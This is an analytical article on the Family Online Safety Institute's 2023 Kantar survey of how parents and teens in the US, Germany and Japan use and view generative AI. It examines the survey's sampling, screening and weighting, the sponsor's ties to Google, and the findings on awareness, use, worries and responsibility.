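# The Family Online Safety Institute's 2023 study of generative AI in families: "Generative AI: Emerging Habits, Hopes and Fears"

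## Who made the study and how it was done

*Generative AI: Emerging Habits, Hopes and Fears* is a 2023 study of how parents and teenagers in the United States, Germany and Japan used generative AI and what they thought of it. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other media in response to prompts. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit in Washington, commissioned and published the study. The market research company Kantar carried it out, and Google paid for it. Kantar first questioned 60 parents and teenagers in small groups or through an online journal. It then surveyed 3,001 pairs, each made up of a parent and a child aged 13 to 17 from the same household.

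FOSI released the results at its annual conference on 13 November 2023, almost a year after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT. Stephen Balkam, FOSI's chief executive, asked in the foreword to *Generative AI* (2023) how the technology would change teaching and homework, how it would affect the job prospects of parents and their children, and who would be accountable for disinformation and deepfakes.

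### FOSI, Kantar and Google

Balkam founded FOSI in 2007. Before that he founded the Internet Content Rating Association, which developed a system for labelling web content, according to the biography in his testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee (Balkam 2025). FOSI gets part of its funding from membership dues. Its members are mostly technology and telecommunications companies and their trade associations, and individuals and government agencies cannot join. FOSI's *Membership* page lists a price of $40,000 for a company with more than 100 employees. The members in 2026 include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and TikTok, so several companies that make generative AI help fund an organisation that studies how families use it.

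Kantar's Futures practice did the work. Two of its senior directors, Kara Sundby and Chris Carbone, presented the findings at the conference. FOSI describes Google only as the study's sponsor. It does not say whether Google commented on the questions or saw the text before publication.

### The interviews and the survey

Kantar began in July 2023 with eight focus groups, four in the United States on 6 and 7 July and four in Germany on 11 and 12 July. In each country, two groups were for parents and two for teenagers, so that neither generation had to talk in front of the other. In Japan, Kantar ran an online journal instead, from 11 to 13 July. Participants could see other people's answers only after posting their own, which keeps early answers from influencing later ones.

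FOSI gives two totals for the teenagers in this phase, 30 in the overview and 32 in the appendix. The country figures are the same in both places (9 in the United States, 11 in Germany, 12 in Japan) and add up to 32, so the 30 is probably a mistake. Twenty-eight parents also took part. These groups are too small to yield percentages, and FOSI does not use them for that. The participants supplied the quotations in the report and helped Kantar design the survey. However, people say different things in a written journal than in a group conversation, so a contrast between a Japanese quotation and a German one may be partly due to the format.

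Kantar then ran the survey online. It first opened the questionnaire to a limited number of people, on 17 August in the United States and on 25 August in Germany and Japan, and launched it fully one or two business days later. FOSI gives no closing date. About 1,000 parent-teen pairs completed the questionnaire in each country. The appendix reports 3,001 "combined parent and teen responses", which could be read as 3,001 people, but FOSI also puts the sample at about 3,000 parents and about 3,000 teens.

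In each pair, the parent answered the first half of the questionnaire and the teenager answered the second. This is the most useful feature of the design, because it lets Kantar compare what parents believe about their teens' use of AI with what the teens report. But a teenager who takes over from a parent may guess that the parent will look at the answers, and may play down uses the parent would dislike, such as help with homework. FOSI does not say whether the teens answered in private, or which child took part when a household had two or more of the right age. If parents could choose, some may have picked the child most interested in computers.

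Kantar asked respondents what they knew about generative AI, and for examples of it, before defining it. The awareness figures therefore depend on what each respondent took the term to mean. Kantar then defined traditional AI as a system that performs a specific task intelligently, learning from data to make decisions or predictions. It defined generative AI as a system that responds to a prompt by creating something new, such as text or an image, from data it already has. FOSI suspects that teenagers were unclear about the distinction, since they reported about the same familiarity with both kinds. The definitions will have helped with the later questions, but some confusion may have remained. Balkam's foreword lists Google Translate among the older forms of AI, while the survey included "translations" among the uses of generative AI that respondents could select.

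### Who could take part

To qualify, an adult had to have a child aged 13 to 17 living at home at least part of the time and had to make, or share in making, decisions about that child's technology. The household needed high-speed internet. Parents also had to allow technology use and screen time, and to have heard of both AI and generative AI. Sundby and Carbone (2023) report in their conference slides, *Generative AI*, that Kantar "terminated" parents who answered "never heard of". Teenagers stayed in the survey whatever they answered about their awareness of AI.

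The rule inflates every figure for parents' use of AI if one reads it as a figure for all parents. Take the American result, that 64% of parents had used or tried generative AI. Let *s* be the share of otherwise eligible parents whom Kantar turned away as unaware, and *u* the share of those people who had nonetheless used the tools. Use among all eligible parents is then

0.64 × (1 − *s*) + *u* × *s*.

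If Kantar had turned away 20% of parents, and none of them had used the tools, the headline figure of 64% would correspond to about 51% of all parents (64% of the remaining 80%). If the rule had removed a third of parents, the figure would fall to about 43%. FOSI does not publish the number turned away, so nobody outside Kantar can calculate the real figure. A fifth is plausible for that year. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) describes a survey of 1,453 American parent-and-teen pairs from September and October 2023, in which 966 of the teens had heard of ChatGPT and about a third had not, though parents may have differed.

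The rule distorts comparisons between parents and teens more, because it excludes only parents who have never heard of generative AI, not teens. For example, if 60% of parents and 60% of teens knew at least a little about generative AI, and another 20% of parents had never heard of it, excluding that 20% would raise the parents' figure to 75% (60 out of 80). The teens' figure would stay near 60%, though it might rise slightly because the children of excluded parents drop out too. Parents would then appear to lead by up to 15 points, even though the two groups were equally aware. The rule could therefore have produced FOSI's finding that parents were slightly more aware than their teens. FOSI discloses the rule beside an asterisk under the awareness chart and again in the appendix. Kantar's *Parents and Teens Dish on Generative AI*, an article for the company's own readers, repeats the American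 figures without mentioning the rule.

The other conditions probably skew the sample in the same direction. Households without fast internet are likely to be poorer or more remote, and parents who forbid screen time are unlikely to be enthusiastic about chatbots. FOSI warns that the results may not hold for households without internet access, but the warning should also cover families with slow connections, who could not take part either.

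### Weighting, recruitment and margin of error

Weighting means counting some answers more than others so that a sample matches the population on a chosen trait. If women are 60% of a sample but should be 54%, each woman's answer counts as 0.9 and each man's as somewhat more than 1. Kantar weighted only by gender, to 54% female in the United States and Japan and 53% in Germany, with 1% in each country for people who identified as non-binary or described themselves in another way. FOSI does not explain whether these targets apply to the parents or the teens.

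Weighting by gender alone is a weak choice. It would not correct for an excess of university graduates or city dwellers in the sample, and both groups may well have taken up AI early. Kantar monitored the sample as the answers came in and sought a mix of household types and socio-economic levels, but FOSI reports neither quotas nor the resulting mix. Pew Research Center weighted its survey of the same season by age, gender, race and ethnicity, region, metropolitan status, income, household size and language proficiency, and for parents by education too. FOSI's later study, *Generative AI in Uncertain Times* (2025), weighted teenagers by race and ethnicity as well as gender.

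A larger gap is that FOSI does not state how Kantar found its respondents. The two main possibilities are a probability sample, in which every household on some list has a known chance of selection, and an opt-in sample of people who volunteered, often for small rewards. Nothing published shows that Kantar used an opt-in sample, but if it did, the answers from young people would be a particular concern. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes an experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, presumably because they were clicking through for the reward. Such a person could complete both halves of a parent-and-teen questionnaire alone, and FOSI describes no check against this. However, Dutwin (2025), writing for the research organisation NORC, notes that opt-in samples often come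 close to known national figures, though they are less stable in subgroups.

FOSI gives no margin of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin on a percentage *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest at *p* = 0.5, where a sample of 1,000 gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. The margin on a difference between two countries is larger, about 4.4 points. Margins are also larger for questions that only users of generative AI answered. Roughly 300 of the Japanese parents had tried it, which gives a margin of 5.7 points. The report has many gaps of two or three points between countries, and these could be due to chance even if the samples were simple random samples.

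The true uncertainty may well be greater. Uneven weights add to it. A simple random sample of 1,453 would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points, but Pew Research Center reported 3.2 for its survey after allowing for weights. Kantar's light weighting would add much less, but only because it leaves the sample's imbalances in place. The formula also covers only random sampling error. It leaves out errors from the screening rule, missing households and people who declined to take part, and those errors do not shrink as the sample grows. If Kantar used volunteers, the formula does not strictly apply at all. Nonresponse is a problem for probability surveys too. Pew's cumulative response rate, which counts everyone lost since the first attempt to recruit them to the panel, was 2.2%.

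*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), lists what survey researchers should disclose. The current version came out more than two years after the FOSI study, so it can serve only as a point of comparison. FOSI did well on disclosing the sponsor, contractor, eligibility rules and sample size, but fell short on the recruitment method, payments to participants, closing date, data quality checks and exact question wording. If a non-probability survey has no model to support a margin of error, AAPOR asks for a plain statement that the sample was non-probability instead of a margin of error. FOSI does not state whether its sample was non-probability.

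### The sponsor's interest

Google had a stake in what parents and teenagers thought of generative AI because it had its own chatbot, then named Bard. Two days after the study's release, Tulsee Doshi, a head of product at Google, announced in *How we've created a helpful and responsible Bard experience for teens* (2023) that Google would open Bard to teenagers in most countries the next day. Doshi credited FOSI with advising the company and quoted Balkam, who cited FOSI's research and praised Google's approach as thoughtful. In its press release, FOSI (2023) quoted Mindy Brooks, Google's general manager for kids and families, as saying that the report would inform how the company introduced new AI features.

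Google's relationship with FOSI began before the study. FOSI announced that Google had joined as a full member and taken a seat on its board when the other members still included AOL and France Telecom. FOSI had also reviewed Google's internet safety curriculum for children before the curriculum launched. Emily Cashman Kirstein, whom FOSI now lists as a child safety manager at Google and vice chair of its board, had been a director since September 2022, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Family Online Safety Institute Us*. FOSI reported revenue of $2.18 million for 2023, with 57% from contributions and 43% from its programmes. The summary filings do not list who paid. Reuters reported in May 2026, in a story KSL ran as *Meta and Google fund US kids' groups*, that FOSI gets most of its revenue from technology companies, including Google.

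Accounts of Meta's role are harder to reconcile. Reuters wrote that Meta is not a member, and FOSI's current member list does not include it. But Antigone Davis, who was Facebook's head of safety, sat on FOSI's board until March 2020. The company most likely left later. The filings list directors but not members, so they don't show whether Meta was still paying dues in 2023.

There are reasons not to dismiss the study. FOSI put Google's name on the cover and again in the appendix. It also printed the lists from which respondents chose, and these do not look rigged in the sponsor's favour, since they contain 32 concerns and risks and only 18 benefits. But FOSI does not describe any barrier between the sponsor and the research. Its website claims a commitment to "transparency, non-partisanship, and evidence-based strategies" and to collaboration with industry, but this statement of values does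 not cover who decides on the questions when a member company pays for a survey.

A sponsor in Google's position has little need to change the numbers, because it can have more effect on which questions are asked and what advice is drawn from the answers. FOSI's advice that parents "should feel motivated to try genAI tools for themselves" did suit Google. But FOSI might have given the same advice without Google's money, since it has long preferred guiding families through new technology to keeping them away from it. The percentages deserve more trust than the advice, within the limits of the sample.

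## What parents and teens knew and how they used the tools

### Awareness of generative AI

Among those surveyed in the United States, 74% of parents and 69% of teens said they knew "a little" or "a lot" about generative AI. In Germany, 69% of parents and 56% of teens said so. The shares were lower in Japan, at 55% of parents and 35% of teens, which FOSI links to the limited range of tools then available in Japanese. The share who said they knew "a lot" ranged from 6% of Japanese teens to 25% of American parents.

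FOSI called the two generations "fairly evenly matched" in awareness, with American and German parents slightly ahead. But the survey excluded parents who answered "never heard of" and kept teens who gave that answer (9% of the American teens, 17% of the German teens and 14% of the Japanese teens).

Leaving those teens out as well, as a rough correction, raises the share of teens who knew at least a little to 76% in the United States (69 out of 91), 67% in Germany (56 out of 83) and 41% in Japan (35 out of 86). The parents' lead disappears in the United States and shrinks from 13 points to 2 in Germany, but is still 14 points in Japan. The correction may slightly overstate teens' awareness, since all the remaining teens live with a parent who had heard of the technology. Even so, only the Japanese figures give much reason to think parents were more aware than teens.

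In the FOSI study, 86% of Japanese teens had at least heard of generative AI, and an outside poll supports that number. The Nippon Foundation's *One Third of Japanese Youths Have Used Generative AI* (2023) reports that 86.4% of 1,000 people aged 17 to 19 were aware of it. They answered online a few days before Kantar opened its survey in Japan.

### Who knew more

Many teens thought their parents knew more about generative AI than they did, the finding FOSI stressed most in its report and press release. In the United States, 45% of teens said so, compared with 36% in Germany and 47% in Japan. Smaller shares (32%, 30% and 21%) said they knew more than their parents, and the rest said they and their parents knew about the same. Kantar counted the finding among the most surprising American results. FOSI said it differed from other technologies, where teens usually feel more expert than their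 parents, but gave no figures on those technologies from the same families.

In the United States, 43% of parents said they knew more about generative AI than their teen, and 32% said their teen knew more. Japanese parents were evenly split, with about a third on each side. In Germany, only 29% of parents thought they knew more, while at least 35% thought their teen did. FOSI wrote that parents "agree that they edge out their teens", but this is true only of the American parents. German parents and teens each tended to say the other knew more, so some of these answers may reflect modesty more than knowledge.

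The screening rule also affects this result, since few teens would name a parent who had never heard of generative AI as the family expert. In an invented but not extreme example, Kantar turns away a fifth of American parents. Half of those parents' teens would say they know more than the parent, and the other half would say they know about the same. Across all families, the share of teens naming the parent would then fall from 45% to 36%, and the share naming themselves would rise from 32% to about 36%, which would erase the parents' lead.

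If the lead was real, its cause is unknown. Magid, a newspaper columnist and internet safety advocate, suggested that parents follow mainstream news more than teens do, and the news was then full of generative AI. That would explain why parents had heard a lot about the tools, but not why they would be better at using them.

FOSI described a "rare (and likely fleeting) moment" for parents to lead their teens, and predicted that teens would pull ahead in knowledge, confidence and frequency of use as the tools spread into everyday products.

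### How many had used the tools

In the United States, 64% of parents and 67% of teens had used or tried generative AI. The figures were 52% and 55% in Germany, and 30% and 29% in Japan. The differences between parents and teens are small enough to be due to chance. However, the screening rule raises the parents' figures more than the teens', so the teens' lead among all American and German families was probably larger than in these figures.

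The chart of these figures is labeled "among those who have used or tried genAI", as it is in FOSI's conference slides. The label cannot be right, because every bar would then be 100%. The text applies the percentages to parents and teens in general, so they almost certainly cover everyone who took the survey. The label was probably copied by mistake from the next chart, on types of use, where it makes sense.

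Parents were more likely than teens to know about generative AI without having tried it. In the United States, the share of parents who knew at least a little about it was 10 percentage points higher than the share who had used it. The gap was 17 points in Germany and 25 in Japan. Among teens, it was 2 points in the United States, 1 in Germany and 6 in Japan. This fits Magid's guess that parents had learned about the technology from the news, and suggests teens had learned about it by using it.

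The "used or tried" category also counts a teen who tried ChatGPT once the same as one who used it every evening, and FOSI published no figures on frequency. It did not break down use by age or gender either, though both probably mattered. In The Nippon Foundation's poll of older teenagers, 36.1% had used generative AI, compared with 29% of the Japanese teens in the FOSI study. Use in the Nippon Foundation poll was higher among young men (41.8%) than young women (30.0%).

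### What they used the tools for

Respondents chose from a list of 23 uses, which FOSI sorted into five categories.

| Category | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Analytical | Search; translation; background research; data analysis; professional advice, such as medical or legal; brainstorming for work |
| Creative | Making or editing images, videos, games or music; writing or editing speeches, poems, papers and essays; getting past writer's block; chatting or asking general questions |
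| Efficiency | Summarising long texts; checking grammar; planning trips or leisure; meal plans; workout routines |
| Structured | Shopping advice; comparing products and prices; drafting emails, texts or CVs; writing or editing code |
| Emotional | Advice on personal or relationship questions; what to say on a dating app; emotional support; mental health advice |

The appendix classes using a chatbot as a search engine as analytical and asking it a general question as creative, though many people would struggle to tell the two apart. It also classes essay writing as creative, but elsewhere in the report FOSI lists it among teens' efficiency activities, together with "math calculations", which are not on the appendix's list.

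Schoolwork therefore has no category of its own. Having a chatbot write an essay on a novel would count as a creative task, having it summarise the novel as an efficiency task, and using it to research the author as an analytical task. The category figures can't show how many teens used generative AI for school, or how many had it do the work for them. In the focus groups, teens knew they could use the tools to avoid schoolwork, but some also described pasting in their own writing and asking how to improve it.

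The next table shows the three categories that FOSI charted in full. The figures for parents' and teens' own use cover only people who had used or tried generative AI. The last column shows what parents believed about their teens.

| Country and task | Parents' own use | Teens' own use | Parents' estimate of teens' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, analytical | 73% | 63% | 70% |
| US, creative | 67% | 61% | 64% |
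| US, efficiency | 59% | 74% | 80% |
| Germany, analytical | 75% | 66% | 77% |
| Germany, creative | 68% | 57% | 72% |
| Germany, efficiency | 55% | 70% | 84% |
| Japan, analytical | 64% | 55% | 57% |
| Japan, creative | 50% | 46% | 43% |
| Japan, efficiency | 42% | 59% | 60% |

In all three countries, teens were more likely than parents to use the tools for efficiency tasks, by 15 to 17 percentage points, while parents were more likely to use them for analytical tasks, by 9 or 10. Parents also led on creative tasks, by 11 points in Germany and 6 in the United States, but the 4-point difference in Japan could easily be chance, with only about 300 users in each generation. The difference on efficiency tasks is among the study's firmer results because it is large and consistent across countries.

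Comparisons between categories are less reliable. FOSI implies, but does not state, that a person counts towards a category by choosing any use in it. If so, categories with more uses will tend to score higher, and the analytical category has six uses while the creative category has four. This could partly explain why parents' analytical use looks so high, but not why parents and teens differ within a category.

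The percentages are also higher than they would be for everyone surveyed, because they count only people who had used generative AI. Of the Japanese teens, 29% had used it, and 59% of those users had used it for efficiency tasks, which is about 17% of all the Japanese teens. The same calculation gives about 50% for American teens. FOSI published no results for the structured category, so its figures leave out coding, one of the best-known uses of chatbots.

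### Emotional support

At least 15% of parents and of teens in each country had used generative AI for emotional support. FOSI does not specify whether these are shares of all respondents or only of users. The category is broad and includes both help with a message on a dating app and advice on mental health. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which used a narrower category, found that 12% of American teens had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice by the autumn of 2025.

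Stated comfort was higher than this. Kantar asked people whether they would be more comfortable talking with generative AI about sensitive personal topics or with a human about their personal concerns. In the United States, 37% of parents and 45% of teens chose the AI, compared with 31% of parents and 38% of teens in Germany, and 45% and 48% in Japan. A majority of every group preferred a human, though the majority was narrow among Japanese teens.

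The two answers add up to 100% in every group, so people apparently could not answer "both" or "neither". A teen who would not discuss a sensitive topic with anyone would still have had to pick one, and might have picked AI as the less embarrassing choice. FOSI suggests that people see AI as more impartial or anonymous. It also reports that 38% of parents and 43% of teens across the three countries are interested in turning to AI for help with sensitive topics. But these figures appear to be averages of the comfort answers, and someone can find a chatbot less awkward than a person without wanting to confide in it.

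In Japan, 48% of teens chose the AI, but only 29% had used this kind of tool. If every teen answered the question, at least 19% preferred one they had never tried. In the American focus groups, one teen thought a chatbot could help emotionally because "words are powerful", even without a real person behind them, but another thought it was "still a robot" that would not fully process emotions.

### What parents believed about their teens' use

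Parents tended to think their teens used generative AI more than the teens reported. The gap was widest in Germany, where parents' estimates exceeded teens' reports by 14 points for efficiency tasks, 11 for analytical tasks and 15 for creative tasks. One German parent in the focus groups had learned of ChatGPT from a daughter who finished a school article unusually fast, and still did not know how much the daughter used it for school.

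FOSI describes American parents as overestimating mainly analytical use, but the gap was almost as large for efficiency tasks (6 points) as for analytical tasks (7 points). For creative tasks it was 3 points. Japanese parents came within 3 points in every category and slightly underestimated creative use. Parents in all three countries correctly ranked efficiency tasks as the most common use, followed by analytical and then creative tasks. However, German parents in particular overestimated how many teens used the tools in these ways.

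In FOSI's chart of use "overall across all uses", parents put their teens' use at 54% in the United States, 50% in Germany and 16% in Japan, while the teens reported 45%, 35% and 13%. FOSI took the small gap in Japan as a sign that parents there had a more accurate picture, probably because fewer teens used AI. Relative to the teens' figures, though, Japanese and American parents both overestimated use by about a fifth, and German parents by more than two fifths.

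The "overall" figures for teens are also well below the shares who had ever used generative AI, which were 67%, 55% and 29%. FOSI doesn't explain the difference or define "overall". The term may refer to current use, since FOSI words another question as "currently or have ever used", or it may be an average across tasks. It cannot mean the share of all teens who had used the tools for anything, because that would match the ever-used figures. It also cannot mean the share of users who chose at least one use, because that could not be lower than the 74% of American users who chose an efficiency task. Unless FOSI clarifies the term, the 45% can't safely be quoted as the share of American teens who used generative AI in 2023.

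Parents' mistakes may not fully explain the gap. Teens may have played down their use, knowing that a parent might see their answers. The two sets of figures may also describe different families. The teens' figures for each task cover only those who had used generative AI, but FOSI does not identify which parents gave the estimates. If only parents who believed their teen used AI gave them, the estimates would leave out teens whose use their parents had missed.

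Kantar had the data to compare each parent's answer with their own teen's, which would have better shown how much parents knew about their teens' use. FOSI published only the totals, which can hide a lot of disagreement. In Japan, 16% of parents and 13% of teens reported teen use on the "overall" measure. Between 3% and 29% of parent-teen pairs could have disagreed, depending on how many of those parents and teens came from the same families. At the high end, Japanese parents would have been poorly informed despite the close totals. In a later survey of American and Australian families, FOSI (2026) found the gap reversed, with 27% of parents and 38% of children reporting that the child had used generative AI in the past week.

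## Hopes, worries, trust and who should keep teens safe

### How parents felt about their teens' use

The Family Online Safety Institute's *Emerging Habits, Hopes and Fears* (2023) found that most parents felt positive about their teens using generative AI: 66% in the United States, 70% in Germany and 59% in Japan.

Some parents counted as positive about generative AI probably also felt anxious. FOSI charted positive, neutral and negative feelings in the three countries, and the nine percentages add up to 343%. They would add up to about 300% if each parent had counted only once.

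FOSI also doesn't say which feelings it counted as positive. It charted interest, comfort, and anxiety or worry separately. German parents were the most interested in their teens' use but much less comfortable with it than American parents. If interest counted as positive, the 70% would include German parents who were curious about the tools but uneasy about their child using them. In the focus groups, German parents were happy to own a robot vacuum cleaner but wary of "serious" new technology, and they mentioned addiction.

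### Choosing between two statements

Kantar measured expectations by showing people two statements and asking which they agreed with more. The percentages below combine the three countries.

| Statement most people chose | Alternative | Parents | Teens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using generative AI will be a vital skill for staying competitive in school or career | Society won't rely on it as much as people are saying | 65% | 66% |
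| It will augment humans, but human creativity will still be needed | It will surpass human capabilities and take over many tasks | 60% | 58% |
| It will make it easier to stay connected with others | It will make it harder | 55% | 57% |

As with the question about confiding in AI or a human, people apparently had to choose one of two statements. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends this format over asking people to agree or disagree with a single statement, because less informed people tend to agree with whatever they read. But a forced choice also produces answers from people who have no opinion.

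Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) measured this effect in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. They asked 4,810 Americans about eight political issues and randomly gave half of them a "don't know" option. Average support for the policies was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it. People who knew little about politics were the most likely to choose "don't know". Among people who gave an opinion, however, the balance between support and opposition moved by only about one point on average.

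In that experiment, when "don't know" was an option, 15% of answers were "don't know" or skipped. If 15% of FOSI's parents had also declined to choose, with the same proportion dropping out from each side, the share who called AI use a vital skill would have fallen from 65% to 55%. On the least familiar issue, the estate tax, 38.5% answered "don't know". At that rate, the share would have been 40%, still well ahead of the alternative but no longer a majority. The results are therefore more reliable for showing which statement was more popular than for showing the exact share who chose it.

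A middle option could have had a similar effect. In *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982), Kalton and Schuman reviewed experiments in which offering a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 49 percentage points. Wang and Krosnick analysed six telephone surveys and found that leaving out the option "about equally" made answers to two-sided questions less reliable.

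The Japanese results suggest that having to choose between statements affected people's answers. At least 63% of Japanese parents and teens chose the "vital skill" statement. But when Kantar asked how likely generative AI was to become part of everyday life and work, only about four in ten thought it somewhat or highly likely. The questions differ, but it is odd to consider a skill vital while doubting that most people will use it.

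The statements in a pair are also not always opposites. Someone could think both that AI skills will matter in many careers and that the talk about AI is overblown. Kantar wrote that most parents and teens believe the benefits will outweigh the drawbacks, but the answers don't show this because none of the three pairs covers that question. Google also used the "vital skill" result commercially, in its announcement of Bard for teens, where Balkam said that most teens and parents expected AI skills to be an important part of their future.

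### The benefits people wanted most

Kantar also asked which possible benefits excited people most, from a list of 7 benefits to society and 11 personal ones. Parents' leading answers were:

- progress in science and healthcare (54%)
- help with learning new things, such as a language or history (48%)
- progress in education (45%)
- better search results (45%)
- help with complex decisions, such as insurance (44%)

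Teens put help with learning first (66%), followed by compiling information so it is easier to understand (59%), spending less time on boring tasks at home (57%), making personal projects more achievable (56%) and progress in education (55%).

These percentages cannot come from people choosing only two benefits, although the chart is labeled "Select top 2 – across personal and societal benefits" and FOSI repeated that instruction in its conference slides. If each person chose two, the percentages for all 18 benefits could add up to no more than 200%, but the five leading answers alone add up to 236% for parents and 293% for teens.

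People may have rated every benefit on a scale. Elsewhere in the report, FOSI uses the term "top-2-box" for the share of people who chose one of the two highest points on a scale, and someone may have turned "top 2 box" into "select top 2". If so, the percentages are possible, but they show how many people liked each benefit when they didn't have to choose between them. It is less likely that people chose two personal benefits and two societal ones. That would fit the parents' figures, but the four personal benefits in the teens' top five add up to 238%, more than the 200% that two choices per person would allow.

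The order of the answers is still informative where the gaps are large. Teens were probably keener on help with learning than on the other benefits, and parents on progress in science and healthcare. Parents' third, fourth and fifth answers are practically tied. Teens' figures are higher than parents' throughout the chart, perhaps because teens rated everything more generously, so the gap on learning (66% for teens, 48% for parents) doesn't show that teens cared more about it.

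FOSI wrote in its summary that parents and teens were most excited about personal benefits. This doesn't quite fit the results, because parents' first choice was a benefit to society. FOSI also wrote that Japanese respondents were the most excited about both personal and societal benefits, but it published no figures by country to support this.

### What parents and teens worried about

FOSI published the top five worries for each group. Job loss ranked first for every group except Japanese teens, who worried most about false information.

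| Group | Five leading worries |
|---|---|
| US parents | Job loss 34%, lost critical thinking 26%, AI surpassing humans 25%, false information 23%, fraud 21% |
| German parents | Job loss 36%, biased information 25%, false information 24%, AI surpassing humans 24%, lost critical thinking 20% |
| Japanese parents | Job loss 38%, false information 36%, missing out on experiences 33%, dependency on AI 30%, plagiarism 29% |
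| US teens | Job loss 42%, false information 30%, new forms of bullying 28%, AI surpassing humans 28%, social manipulation 26% |
| German teens | Job loss 39%, AI surpassing humans 33%, new forms of bullying 32%, false information 31%, social manipulation 27% |
| Japanese teens | False information 47%, reduced motivation 38%, AI surpassing humans 38%, job loss 37%, dependency on AI 36% |

The 20% figure for German parents on critical thinking may be a misprint, because FOSI lists it second even though it is the lowest of the five. FOSI also wrote that teens "especially in the US and Japan" worried more than their parents about job loss. The figure for American teens is 8 points higher than their parents', but the figure for Japanese teens is 1 point lower.

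FOSI singled out two worries as specific to families. Many American and German parents feared that their teens would lose the ability to think critically. One American parent compared generative AI to a calculator, which a child should use only after learning to do without it. American and German teens worried more about bullying, including harassment with fake images. Bullying was not in any parent group's top five worries. Some teens shared the parents' concern about thinking skills. Japanese teens ranked reduced motivation second among their worries, and a German teen in the focus groups feared that people would get lazy and stop using their brains.

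The chart of worries also has a doubtful label, which says that people selected their "top two". The Japanese teens' five leading answers add up to 196%. If they had chosen two items from one list of 32, the total would be 200%, leaving only 4 points for the other 27 items. That is hard to believe when the fifth item had 36%. Kantar probably asked two questions, since FOSI's appendix splits the items into 25 "concerns" and 7 "risks", and respondents may have chosen up to two from each list.

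That would affect the ranking, because job loss and false information are both on the list of seven. A person choosing two items at random would pick any given item 29% of the time from a list of seven, but only 8% of the time from a list of 25. Job loss is above 29% in every group, at 34% to 42%, but false information is below it among American parents, at 23%. Lost critical thinking, which is on the longer list, reached 26% among the same parents, about three times the rate expected by chance. If Kantar did ask two questions, American parents' worry about critical thinking stands out more than FOSI's ranking suggests.

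A ready-made list can also lead more people to choose items they would not have thought of themselves. In an experiment described by Kalton and Schuman, 59% of people chose a feeling of accomplishment from a list of things they might want in a job, but only 21% gave a comparable answer in their own words. Pew Research Center advises offering no more than four or five options in most cases, and randomising their order because people filling in a questionnaire tend to choose items near the top. Kantar offered many more, and FOSI does not report whether the order varied. As Magid pointed out, the answers measure the risks people perceive, which may differ from the real ones.

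### Misinformation, privacy and cheating

Misinformation may have worried people more than its ranking shows. At least five items on the list covered it in some form, including false information, inaccurate output and difficulty filtering out bias. People worried about misinformation in general could have split their choices among these items. FOSI did not publish how many people chose at least one of them, and adding the percentages would count some people twice.

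The list included privacy as "mishandling of personal information", but it was not in any group's top five. Families may still have cared about it, since each person could choose only a few items and FOSI reports that interview participants raised it.

When Kantar asked what would ease people's concerns, data transparency came first for four of the six groups. The exceptions were German teens, who put school courses first, and Japanese teens, who did not put data transparency in their top three. FOSI uses the term mainly for openness about where an AI system's data comes from and whether it is authentic, so a company could be transparent in this sense without protecting the privacy of teenagers' chats.

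The list did not include cheating by name. The closest items were plagiarism, defined as stealing or copying other people's work, and harm to "authentic / actual learning". Neither means quite the same as cheating, so the study cannot show how many parents worried about it. A student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot may not have copied anyone, and a parent could worry about plagiarism because of what AI companies do with artists' work. Plagiarism was in the top five only for Japanese parents. In its 2025 survey, FOSI asked American teens directly about their own cheating.

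One German parent learned by chance that their daughter was using generative AI for homework. The parent felt "helpless at first", disliked that the work was not entirely the daughter's own, and was unsure how to talk to her about it. No single item on Kantar's list would have captured this mix of concerns about cheating, learning and parental authority.

### Trust in the answers

FOSI reports that parents and teens were hesitant to trust the accuracy of generative AI but used it anyway. This finding comes from the interviews with 60 people, and FOSI published no survey figures on trust. The closest survey item, worry about "lack of accuracy in output generated", was not in any group's top five.

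The interviews still help show what people meant by trust. One American parent's trust depended on the task. This parent trusted AI with a letter, a recipe or a résumé, but asked, "Do I trust it to give me the causes of the Vietnam War?" A Japanese teen partly trusted it and thought using it at all required some trust. One German parent trusted no technology, and used WhatsApp with misgivings because it had been needed for school during the pandemic. A survey would count people like this parent as users, so high use is poor evidence of high trust.

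German teens disagreed about what made an answer reliable. One preferred Google because it offered several sources to check. Another preferred ChatGPT because it gave a detailed answer without a list of links. The lack of links makes the answer harder to check.

### Who should keep teens safe

Kantar asked who was most responsible for making teens' experiences with generative AI safe, and offered seven choices, including teens themselves. Among American parents, 49% named parents, 14% government and 12% companies. Opinion outside the United States was divided. German and Japanese teens were the groups most likely to choose government, but no more than 29% of any group did.

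Turner Lee, Balkam and Sundby (2023) discussed the results in *Generative AI, parents, and teens*, a Brookings Institution podcast. The episode's written summary describes government involvement in teens' use as "more prominent" in Germany and Japan. The study does not show this, because Kantar asked who ought to be responsible and did not measure what any government was doing.

FOSI separately asked parents how much responsibility they themselves had. In the United States, 75% said "a lot" or "quite a bit", compared with 65% in Germany and 30% in Japan. FOSI presents these figures as the share who believe that parents have the *primary* responsibility, but a parent can feel very responsible and still think that companies should do more.

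The low Japanese figure need not mean that parents there cared less. One parent wrote in the online journal that parents should raise children to protect themselves and let them make their own choices, "because failure is necessary". Another expected the government to regulate AI but thought only the company providing a service could take "responsibility" for it. That parent probably meant liability for harm, while an American parent may have meant supervision at home, so some of the difference between countries could come from how people understood the word.

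### What parents wanted to know

In Japan, 73% of parents said they needed more information to have a meaningful conversation with their teen about using generative AI safely, compared with 47% in Germany and 34% in the United States. The only other answer was that they had enough information, so these shares may include parents who were unsure.

In countries where parents felt better informed, more of them had already talked to their teen about generative AI: 67% in the United States, 61% in Germany and 35% in Japan. FOSI suggests that a lack of information keeps parents from having this conversation. That is plausible, but three countries are too few to establish it. Parents may also have felt informed because they had already talked to their teen, or families in Japan may have had less to discuss because fewer of them used the tools.

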